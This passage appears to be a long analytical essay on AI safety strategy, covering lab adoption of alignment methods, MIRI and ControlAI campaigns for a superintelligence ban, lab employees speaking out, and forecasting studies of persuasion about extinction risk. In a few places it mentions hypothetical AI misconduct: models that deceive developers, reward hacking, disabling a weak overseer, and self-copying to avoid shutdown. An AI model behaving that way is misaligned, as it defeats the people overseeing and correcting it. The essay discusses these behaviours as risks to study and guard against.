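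But even a useful method may need someone to promote it. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay thought machine-learning researchers greatly underrated techniques that help people supervise models, even by the standard of short-term usefulness alone. The commenter blamed poor marketing, a lack of benchmarks, and the need for human subjects and a fair amount of computing power.

Methods can also be easy to adopt because they don't do much. In the discussion where Hollerith gave his estimate, another participant imagined a project that a lab is 90 percent likely to use but that has almost no chance of preventing extinction. A project with only a 30 percent chance of being used would be far better if it reduced the risk. Researchers who choose their work by asking what labs will accept may end up with the first project.

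If an alignment method is costly, researchers and company leaders can still have the disagreement about danger that a ready-made solution was supposed to avoid. Suppose a researcher proves that a new training method prevents models from deceiving their developers. A chief executive may accept the proof and still doubt that his models would deceive anyone. The researcher then needs evidence that the lab's models have the problem and that the method fixes it. To get it, she needs access to those models, so she has to talk to the lab before her solution is finished.

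*Theories that few people can check* are attractive because tests can't cover everything. RHollerith gives the example of a circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs of numbers, so nobody could test them all in a lifetime, even with a million copies of the circuit. A mathematical proof can cover every pair, and it would convince an engineer because everyone agrees about what division is. But a proof that an AI would pursue Orthogonal's formula would not show that the formula leads to a good future, which is what a lab's leaders would most want to know. They would have to rely on experts, and they would listen first to their own, whose careers are in the kind of AI that Orthogonal wants to replace.

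### Would a lab pay 10 percent more?

Ruthenis asks readers to imagine that somebody invents a trick tomorrow that solves alignment but increases the computing power needed for training by 10 percent or is a bit awkward to implement. He wonders whether the whole AI community would adopt it or ignore it. Perhaps, after a long campaign, the industry's leaders would promise to use it as soon as they trained a model that seemed dangerous, and would then fatally misjudge which model was dangerous.

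People who worry about AI will have to convince the industry at some point that safety is worth some trouble. If they can't do it now, Ruthenis asks, "what would change then?" He doubts the obvious answer, that a concrete solution would give them more credibility than vague prophecies of doom.

Ruthenis also doesn't expect the solution to be so tidy. Progress in modern AI comes largely from tinkering, so even a solution with sound mathematical foundations might reach the labs as a collection of messy tricks that only improve the odds. Engineers might have to adjust these tricks for every new type of model and use them whenever they ran a sufficiently large one. Even researchers who didn't take alignment seriously would have to do this properly in every experiment. Ruthenis concludes that humanity will survive if and only if the AI industry takes the risk seriously, and that a solution found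 by outsiders is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Needing 10 percent more computing power would not set a lab back far. If a lab quadruples the computing power it uses for its largest model each year, needing 10 percent more for the same performance would put it about 25 days behind a rival that ignored the trick. Anthropic has postponed its next model by longer than that, but the postponement applies to only one model, while Ruthenis's trick would require the extra 10 percent for every model.

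A lab also wouldn't have to persuade every careless researcher to use the tricks. It could build the tricks into the software that starts every training run, so nobody would have to remember them. The lab would still need some experts who cared enough to adapt the tricks to new types of model, but they could be on its safety team.

Ruthenis's question about what would change is harder to answer. Christiano gave one answer in December 2022, in a discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture. He thought the labs weren't slowing down because they believed existing AI systems posed very little risk, and he agreed about the risk. He expected two kinds of evidence to convince the leading labs later. Researchers might show in an experiment that a model behaved well until it was clever enough to disable a weak overseer, then disabled it without any earlier failed attempts. Tests might also show that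 a real system had some chance of taking over. Alfour expected people to dismiss the experiment as artificial and insist that the system already in use was safe.

Events have partly supported Christiano. The Hugging Face attack helped convince Amodei to slow down, so at least one leader has responded to evidence about what AI systems do. But Alfour's doubts were about experiments, and the attack was a real incident. It also had nothing to do with whether anyone had solved alignment. The best answer to Ruthenis is that the danger may become easier to see while researchers work, so that leaders are ready for a solution by the time it exists. This assumes that a warning will come before a catastrophe.

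Another commenter on Ruthenis's essay argued that someone who learned to align a general intelligence would very probably also have learned how to build one efficiently, so researchers who solved the hard parts of alignment would be far ahead of the industry and would not need its cooperation. Ruthenis answered that alignment research may improve capabilities, but people who work directly on capabilities will probably improve them faster. His answer looks stronger now than in 2022, because building a frontier model takes so much money that a nonprofit with a brilliant idea would still need a lab to use it. The same commenter pointed out that persuading the industry would only delay unsafe AI. Computing power would keep getting cheaper, and eventually some hacker would build an unsafe AI in a basement unless somebody had solved alignment.

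### Who decides that the problem is solved?

Even if a lab were willing to pay for a solution, its leaders would have to recognize one. Researchers who disagree about why AI is dangerous will also disagree about what would make it safe. In a discussion between Christiano and Alfour, Christiano predicted that labs would spend 5 to 50 percent of their total investment on alignment, depending on how serious the risks looked, and Alfour predicted 1 to 5 percent. Christiano suspected that they differed mostly over what counted as real alignment work. He thought, for example, that using AI assistants to help people supervise other AI systems could be useful progress. Alfour feared that a well-supervised model would become part of a larger system that had its own tools and notes and that nobody had aligned.

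Orthogonal goes further and believes that most attempts to control what goes on inside current AI systems are mistaken and that publishing them does harm. If a lab adopted an algorithm that Christiano considered a breakthrough, Orthogonal would think the lab was no safer.

A leader facing such a dispute has an incentive to believe whichever expert recommends the cheapest method. He can believe this expert sincerely, particularly if his doubts make him want reassurance. Hollerith may be right that leaders would adopt an effective method, but they might first adopt an ineffective one and stop looking.

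One reply is that people can agree on a test without agreeing on a theory. Christiano thought researchers could produce reward hacking in the laboratory and then measure whether a remedy worked. Reward hacking means that a model gets a high score in ways its developers didn't intend. If a method depends on understanding a model's internals, researchers can try it on models that are not yet dangerous. A sceptic could say in advance which result would change his mind. Christiano admitted that such tests may miss the worst cases. If human raters train a model not to cheat, the method may work until the model is cleverer than the raters, and a model that deceives its developers might give no warning.

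Labs can also adopt a precaution without calling it a solution. Herd's combination of several methods doesn't require everyone to agree that any one of them is enough. This makes adoption easier but loses part of the appeal of solving alignment first, because a lab with ten partial safeguards still has to decide whether they are good enough to go ahead.

People who would rather persuade leaders to slow down have the same difficulty, because a lab that stops has to decide when it is safe to start again. Somebody at Anthropic will have to judge in January whether the company's security progress is good enough, and will need technical evidence.

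## The case for plans that do not need the companies' consent

Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether it has made enough progress to resume training. Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares think no company should have the final say on such a question. Persuasion and technical research both leave the decision with the companies, whose leaders can reject an argument or decline to use a safer method. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call on governments to stop the race to superintelligence, whether or not the companies agree.

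### Plans that survive a refusal

In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that policymakers ask what would happen to a plan if Altman, the head of Google or the people behind the Chinese company DeepSeek refused to go along with it. If the plan would fail, they consider it "no plan at all". They expect the heads of AI companies to object loudly to any plan that would work.

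They also doubt that a willing chief executive could achieve much. They argue that if Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and its partner Microsoft would resist and might replace him with someone who kept the money coming in. If he succeeded, another company or country would, in their view, build superintelligence anyway.

Yudkowsky and Soares also thought that, as of 2025, the executives of the top AI companies did not seem honest or rule-abiding enough to make deals with. They base this partly on public reports and partly on private dealings, which readers can't check. At least one of the two had dealt with the head of every leading lab. If a policymaker needs a lab leader's input, they suggest Hassabis as the least bad choice, because he is the only one they have seen keep his word consistently. They have low confidence in this advice, and they mention that some founders of rival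 companies say they were driven by fear of Hassabis. The rest of their case would stand even if they had misjudged every executive, because a board can replace an honest executive and a rival can overtake him.

They advise policymakers to consult people with no stake in the outcome, such as independent researchers and outside scientists with a good record. A halt would also require experts on making chips, building data centres and checking whether other countries comply.

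The argument gives campaigners a reason to spend their time on people who can pass laws. It does not show that talking to the labs is useless, since a government could ask Hassabis for technical advice and still overrule him.

### How MIRI and ControlAI try to reach governments

MIRI came to this view after two decades of technical work. It says on its website that its efforts failed to prevent the present emergency and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until somebody solves alignment. It changed course in 2023. That November its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave evidence to a US Senate forum on doomsday scenarios and submitted a *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023). The new strategy had three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, public communication, and continued research (MIRI, 2024). In its April newsletter,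 MIRI (2024) explained that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments.

MIRI's communications plan makes policymakers the main audience. MIRI (2024) says it wants to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of political opinions people can express without seeming extreme. It also makes the more modest request that governments and labs build an "off-switch" so that they could shut down AI development if they later decided to.

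Since then, MIRI's Technical Governance Team has published its proposed agreement to limit AI training and some research. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) describes a daily news service called AI StopWatch, an opinion article in The Hill urging the United States to lead a global halt, and a debate whose host, Neil deGrasse Tyson, endorsed a treaty banning superintelligence. These activities may well have influenced policymakers, but listing them doesn't show that they did. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a commenter asked for concrete reasons to donate to MIRI when other organisations work hard to answer funders' questions about results.

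ControlAI publishes more figures. Its founding assumption is that most lawmakers have never heard of the risk of extinction and that no country will accept the cost of preventing superintelligence until its leaders understand why they should. It therefore contacts lawmakers directly, tells them about the danger without softening it, and asks them to act. Eventually it wants a coalition of countries to enforce a ban with inspections and sanctions, as they do for nuclear weapons. ControlAI (2026) reports these results, from a team of fewer than 15 people:

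- By March 2026 its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices.
- About half of the UK lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign, and it has more than 110 such supporters.
- In Canada and Germany, with one employee in each country, it went from about 50 lawmakers briefed to more than 100 in two months.
- More than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain used its online tools to contact their lawmakers.
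- Its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

A cross-party group of Canadian MPs and senators also signed a statement calling for an international ban with verification, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. Conjecture's Connor Leahy now leads ControlAI's American work. The organization says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025.

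ControlAI counts its own successes and uses them to attract donors, but *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers some outside support. It compares ControlAI's recruitment of parliamentarians with eight other British campaigns, including Greenpeace's Climate Vote, and favours more funding for people who take extinction from AI seriously. However, lawmakers who agree to a briefing are probably more open to the message than those who don't, and ControlAI's 110 supporters are fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses. Signing a statement that superintelligence threatens national security also carries little risk for a politician, so a signature, like a lab leader's speech, is weaker evidence of influence than a decision that follows from it.

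### From briefings to bills

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence in the UK. ControlAI drew up the bill, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, so in this case an outsider clearly influenced the text.

In a letter published by ControlAI, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel introduced the bill as a private member's bill, and very few of those become law because Parliament gives them so little time.

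The American proposal is more drastic. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Companies could not train or modify such systems until the new department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* calls the "corporate death penalty".

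This is the kind of plan that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, since no chief executive has to agree to it. It is much harder to tell whether MIRI or ControlAI helped bring it about. Sanders had already held a forum on the existential threat from AI in April, and by September he could cite the Hugging Face attack as well. ControlAI's briefings in Congress are one of several possible causes.

### Should safety researchers speak out?

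Many people who fear extinction from AI take jobs at the labs to make them safer. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual and Bagiński (2025) argued that many of these people consider the race unacceptably dangerous, would prefer a ban on AGI, and should say so publicly. To keep some political goodwill, these employees could avoid calling the race insane, or say they will cooperate if enough others do and otherwise try to win.

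Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was sceptical in the comments. Famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton were already warning the public, while the labs' chief executives were not asking anyone to shut them down. He doubted that a handful of less famous employees would add much, and he would have been shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of employees agreed to make such a statement. He also didn't think a global ban was clearly the best practical solution.

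Soares, who argued with him at length, thought that a dozen respected people at one lab could make a difference. He distinguished between a lab that says AI is risky and one that asks governments to shut down every lab, including itself. Several elected officials had told him they noticed that the labs weren't asking for this. He thought that if researchers asked for it first, their leaders might find it easier to do so later.

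Nanda was more sympathetic to the aim of changing opinion inside a lab, but he would use other methods, such as writing a memo arguing for a halt or posting alarming examples of AI behaviour in popular internal channels. Most safety researchers have no public profile, so their colleagues would be more likely to notice an internal message than a public statement. An internal message would also be less likely to embarrass the company. Soares accepted that, for a little-known researcher, an earnest attempt to change the internal culture was probably better than a public statement.

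They disagreed more about researchers who do speak in public. Nanda said that large companies generally let employees give interviews as long as they don't cause trouble, and that communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast. Someone who called for a halt would probably lose permission to speak to the media, and might be fired for repeatedly defying instructions. Nanda accepted these limits because media work was a small part of his impact. He worried more that senior figures would come to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers and stop listening to them on matters where they could otherwise help.

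Soares was thinking of a researcher who, in an interview about technical work, briefly mentions that it would be better if everyone stopped. He thought that if a company punished even that, alignment researchers would do better to leave and publicly say why, because staying helps the company look as though it has the danger under control. Nanda replied that companies could still claim to do alignment even if all the worried researchers resigned, because many other employees work on making models do what users want, and a policymaker might not see the difference.

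Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic a year later, in September 2026, gave some support to Soares. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Coxon warned on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, says that people had already begun to admit they thought AI might kill everyone, and that Coxon's resignation led many more to do so. The Hugging Face attack two months earlier had made Coxon's audience more receptive than it would have been in 2025.

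Some employees also spoke out without leaving. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, publicly supported the Sanders–Casar bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Scholz said he was not speaking for his employer. MIRI counts more than a thousand employees who called for a potential industry slowdown. Nanda's guess of 50 was for a stronger statement, so MIRI's count doesn't refute him, but it does suggest that employees' willingness to speak out can change quickly.

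### Does access buy silence?

The people who can influence a lab from inside need its leaders' trust, and they may soften what they say to keep it. Outsiders who value their meetings with executives have the same incentive.

Nanda's account supports part of this charge. He said listeners should assume that anyone who publicly represents a large company is not fully speaking their mind. He applied this to his own 80,000 Hours interview and was sorry that some viewers might draw wrong conclusions from it. He tries to say only true things and avoids subjects where he can't say anything worthwhile.

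Another participant in the discussion, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly, especially at OpenAI, even when he hardly cared whether he kept his job. Looking back, he could often find nothing concrete worth fearing. He had once agreed with Nanda but now thought that people who rely on internal influence may strengthen the taboo against honesty, because everyone watches what everyone else is willing to say.

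Outsiders can't easily tell how common this is, because a researcher who sincerely holds a moderate view sounds the same as one who is being careful. Nanda has doubts about a ban, so he isn't necessarily holding back to keep his access. An adviser can also be blunt with executives and discreet in public. If that happens often, it mainly hurts the plans that depend on governments, because legislators miss the private warnings, hear interviews about promising research, and conclude that the experts aren't worried.

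### What happens if governments have the final say

Even if companies cannot veto a plan, governments still can, and they may use that veto badly or act too late. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, when the House had only a week left before its break for the midterm elections. Democrats won both chambers in November, as HK01 reports in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI*, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence to be their first priority. But Donald Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

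In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs ControlAI, urges governments to act now rather than wait for another warning. That urgency is also an argument against relying on governments alone, because a company can delay its own model within days.

A government that hears about superintelligence may also want it. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He seemed not to know what AI researchers mean by the term, so a good briefing might change his mind. But a president who learned how powerful superintelligence might be could also react as Elon Musk did when he helped to found OpenAI, and start a national programme to build it first. ControlAI risks this to some extent by presenting superintelligence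 to lawmakers as a national security issue, although it tries to make extinction the main point.

A ban could do damage in other ways. Dean Ball, a critic of such bans, argues that people are more comfortable signing a general call for a ban than any detailed version, and that the global coordination needed to enforce one could be very bad. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz objects that Ball offers no real third option. Without coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and Mowshowitz doubts that people would like to sign up for that either. Both have a point. The Sanders–Casar bill shows why the details matter. A strict ban on modifying large models could stop a company from repairing a dangerous one, unless the new department allowed exceptions. The official summary suggests that it might, since the department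 would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

Regulators also need information that the companies have. An expert on chips can help find a hidden data centre but can't say whether the model inside it would resist being shut down. MIRI's proposed agreement partly avoids this problem by limiting the scale of training, which inspectors can estimate from hardware. The limit would need regular revision, though, because better algorithms let a company build an equally capable model with less computing power, and its own researchers will usually know about the improvement first. The law can force companies to share what they know. The Frontier Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies could still hand over the minimum and leave the auditors to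 work out what was missing.

Supporters of engagement can also argue that a slowdown is easier to enact if the labs want it. In June 2026, MIRI told its readers that it was an excellent time to ask their representatives for an international halt, now that Anthropic had expressed support for having the option to pause AI development. ControlAI also cites the chief executives' warnings when it explains the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares can welcome such help as long as their plan does not depend on it.

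The labs' support is not enough by itself. After their leaders called for a slower pace in September, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them, and he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Campaigners may also have to ask for a milder law to win the labs' support, because a chief executive who would accept a slower pace for everyone has obvious reasons to oppose a bill that could dissolve his company.

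## Whether discussion changes beliefs about AI risk

ControlAI mostly briefs lawmakers who have never heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction, whereas the people who run frontier labs have known it for years. An hour of discussion can change a newcomer's views, but weeks of it may barely change the views of someone who already knows the arguments and disagrees.

### An hour at Harvard

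In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes for questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how likely the audience thought it was, before and after the event, that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

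People who had known less about the subject tended to change their estimates more. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, three-quarters kept the same estimate, and the average rose by 3 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept the same estimate and two became less worried. These groups had given similar estimates before the talk, so the experts had not started out more sceptical.

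Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk on people who had chosen to hear it. Their median estimate beforehand was already about 50 percent, whereas AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. Some of the audience may have felt they ought to raise their estimates, and a survey taken that night can't show whether any increase lasted a month. Ten experts are also too few to prove much. But lab leaders have more in common with those ten than with the newcomers. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

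### Four months of argument for prizes

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict the future, has tested discussion on much harder cases. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. They made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change in four stages. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to share their best arguments.

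Experts and superforecasters competed in teams for money in the tournament Scott Alexander (2023) describes in *The Extinction Tournament*, but they did not converge on good estimates. The hope was that they would do so by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent and the chance of extinction at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put them at 2.13 and 0.38 percent.

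Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that "neither side materially moved the other's views". They find this puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents, who would revise their beliefs in proportion to the evidence. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people would be. This helps to explain why they didn't change their views, but it explains less well why the superforecasters didn't either.

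Readers of the results offered a simpler explanation, that the participants hadn't really tried. Alexander suspected that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, which also covered a dozen other questions, was too little. One participant said that engagement fell as the tournament went on, and another hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

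### Eight weeks between sceptics and the concerned

FRI tested these complaints in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and explained their views well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

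Participants received an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week over eight weeks. The sceptics read background material and questioned specialists, including at least one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views and look for facts that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

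Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse so severe that, for example, the human population stayed below one million for a million years.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Average | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Range | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |

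The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The sceptics' median rose by 0.02 points while their average fell, so it is hard to say that they moved in either direction.

Discussion doesn't explain most of the fall on the concerned side either. Six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. Three of the six cited policy, saying that governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of those three went from 60 to 30 percent. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like it came from debate, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

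If the median hours were typical, the 22 participants spent about 1,200 hours in total, not counting the moderators' time. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade a determined sceptic to worry about extinction. However, FRI chose these people because they disagreed strongly and could defend their positions, while a campaigner could choose someone who was still undecided.

Experience with adversarial collaborations elsewhere suggests that the result was at the poor end of the normal range. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in these projects reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but many better understood when it held.

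### Why the gap stayed open

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, misunderstanding was probably not the main reason the disagreement persisted. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched the arguments the other side had given for itself. A reader who commented on the report noticed one omission. The concerned participants' own list began with the point that survival would require many things to go right, but the sceptics' version left this out. The sceptics had themselves argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Each side therefore treated a different outcome as the default and asked the other to prove a long chain of events.

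Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that could happen by 2030, and made forecasts on the best 33. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

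Such figures have to be low if the sceptics' beliefs are consistent. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't also believe that he has a 20 percent chance of later raising it to 1 percent, because that chance alone implies a risk of at least 0.2 percent today. Sceptics can still change their minds a great deal when something happens that they thought unlikely, and they said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would affect them in a way that theory had not.

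The two groups also differed in what would change their minds. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. A breakthrough in alignment might reassure a concerned participant without changing the view of a sceptic who had never expected the problem to arise.

The two groups disagreed most about the long-term future. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humanity as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, because they expected robots to lag behind software, some important tasks to still need people, and companies or governments to hold some systems back. The sceptics put the chance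 of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30 percent, fairly close to the concerned group's 40 percent. The gap was wider for the period before 2100, with a median of 7.6 percent among the sceptics and 35 percent in the concerned group.

A lab leader who thinks like these sceptics can sincerely agree that AI is dangerous and still see no reason to delay this year's model. An adviser who keeps explaining why superintelligence would be dangerous is arguing for something the leader already accepts. It would be more useful to ask when the leader expects the danger and what signs he expects to see first.

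The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a cleverer species, reached their continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted as a way to predict anything. An hour of debate about the details of AI won't change how a person weighs theory against precedent.

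One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would become more or less worried by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new information. A campaigner might therefore influence an executive more by convincing the engineers he trusts than by meeting him.

### Whether the arguments deserved to win

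Failure to persuade someone counts against discussion only if the argument was sound. One reader of FRI's summary suggested that the concerned group relied so much on theory because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen. The sceptics could point to history, since nobody has ever built a superintelligence.

Another reader replied that this was probably the right explanation but didn't show that the concerned group was right. The reader argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had failed to persuade intelligent people with a good record of prediction. The reader also thought the concerned group had more reason to be biased, since being right would make them some of the most important people in history, while a superforecaster would lose little by raising their estimate to 2 or 3 percent.

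The superforecasters' record on AI now looks somewhat weaker, because they underestimated the pace of progress by more than the experts did. By July 2025, AI systems had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

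Over all 38 questions with known answers, including those on climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy had no clear relation to anyone's view of long-term risk, so the results don't show that worried experts are better judges of that risk. Someone can predict test scores well and still be wrong about extinction. A chief executive therefore can't tell from these results which side is better at predicting extinction, and he can go on trusting the experts he trusted before.

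People may not need to agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe to support the same precautions. Several sceptics thought that even their own low estimates were worryingly high. One said that policy should be the same whether the chance that 60 percent of humanity would die was 1 percent or 25 percent. In Grace's model of an AI race, such a difference could decide whether a player should build, but many useful precautions require a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the race. For example, a sceptic and a pessimist might both want a lab to test its models for attempts to avoid shutdown.

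### Debates among specialists

Long conversations between people who already work on AI safety have similarly improved understanding but produced little agreement. In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky began a series of written discussions with Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and later with Paul Christiano and others. MIRI published the transcripts over several months, starting that November.

Yudkowsky debated AI risk with Ngo and Christiano, and none of the three gave up his main position. Yudkowsky and Ngo argued about how hard alignment would be. Yudkowsky held that an AI able to protect the world from other dangerous AIs would have to plan so powerfully towards its goals that it would be extremely dangerous too. Ngo thought that AI systems might do a lot of valuable scientific work before they became dangerous in that way. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued mainly about how fast AI would advance.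 Christiano expected AI to transform the economy in steps that people could see coming, while Yudkowsky expected more abrupt jumps.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction on which they differed and settled on the Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave AI about an 8 percent chance of a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. Almost four years later, AI reached the gold-medal standard. Because Yudkowsky had given this outcome about twice the probability, an onlooker who had thought the two men equally likely to be right would now favour him by roughly two to one, but only on matters where the Olympiad was a fair test of their theories.

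At the end of 2022, Conjecture tried to hold similar discussions with staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, along with funders, nonprofits and independent researchers. Conjecture hoped that public statements would make people more consistent, let readers point out mistakes and give the companies a clearer idea of one another's positions. Participants could edit the transcript or veto its publication.

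Most of the people Conjecture approached were keen, but many asked their employers and then said they couldn't share their views in public. Conjecture did not say which organisations had refused. At least one person each from OpenAI, DeepMind and Christiano's Alignment Research Center agreed to take part, as did one independent researcher. Nobody from Anthropic is listed, though this doesn't show that Anthropic forbade its staff to take part.

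The OpenAI discussion took place, but the company strongly recommended that its employee not publish it, and Conjecture kept it private. The DeepMind discussion was still pending approval when Conjecture announced it was pausing the project. Only the conversations with Christiano and John Wentworth were ready for publication, and neither man worked at a frontier lab. Christiano's exchange with Gabriel Alfour about how labs would respond to evidence came from this project.

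Conjecture blamed the failure partly on its own low standing in the field and hoped that someone more prominent would try again. One commenter suspected that the companies' caution came more from nervous lawyers and personnel departments than from an effort to protect secrets. Either way, that caution affects public debate more than private persuasion. The OpenAI researcher talked to Conjecture and may have learned something or changed their mind. Outsiders can't find out, which is one reason good evidence about persuasion inside the labs is scarce.

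### Researchers who listened, and one who came round

Vael Gates, then at Stanford, had more success with private conversations. In early 2022 Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI and put the main arguments to them. When Gates followed up some months later, about half of those who replied said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and roughly 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work.

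The researchers reported these effects themselves, and some may have exaggerated them out of politeness. Even so, the drop from one half to 15 percent is a warning that changing people's beliefs may not change what they do. Most of the researchers whose beliefs had changed did nothing about it at work, although a researcher can start a small project without asking a board or giving up revenue.

Gates and Collin Burns also asked 28 machine-learning researchers to read introductions to AI risk and say which they found convincing. The researchers tended to prefer technical pieces by people in their own field to philosophical ones. FRI's sceptics, who had quite different backgrounds, also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Rohin Shah's complaint that almost nobody could give him a sound argument for alignment work fits the same pattern. A lab's engineers would probably be more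 willing to listen to someone who brought an experiment on a model like theirs.

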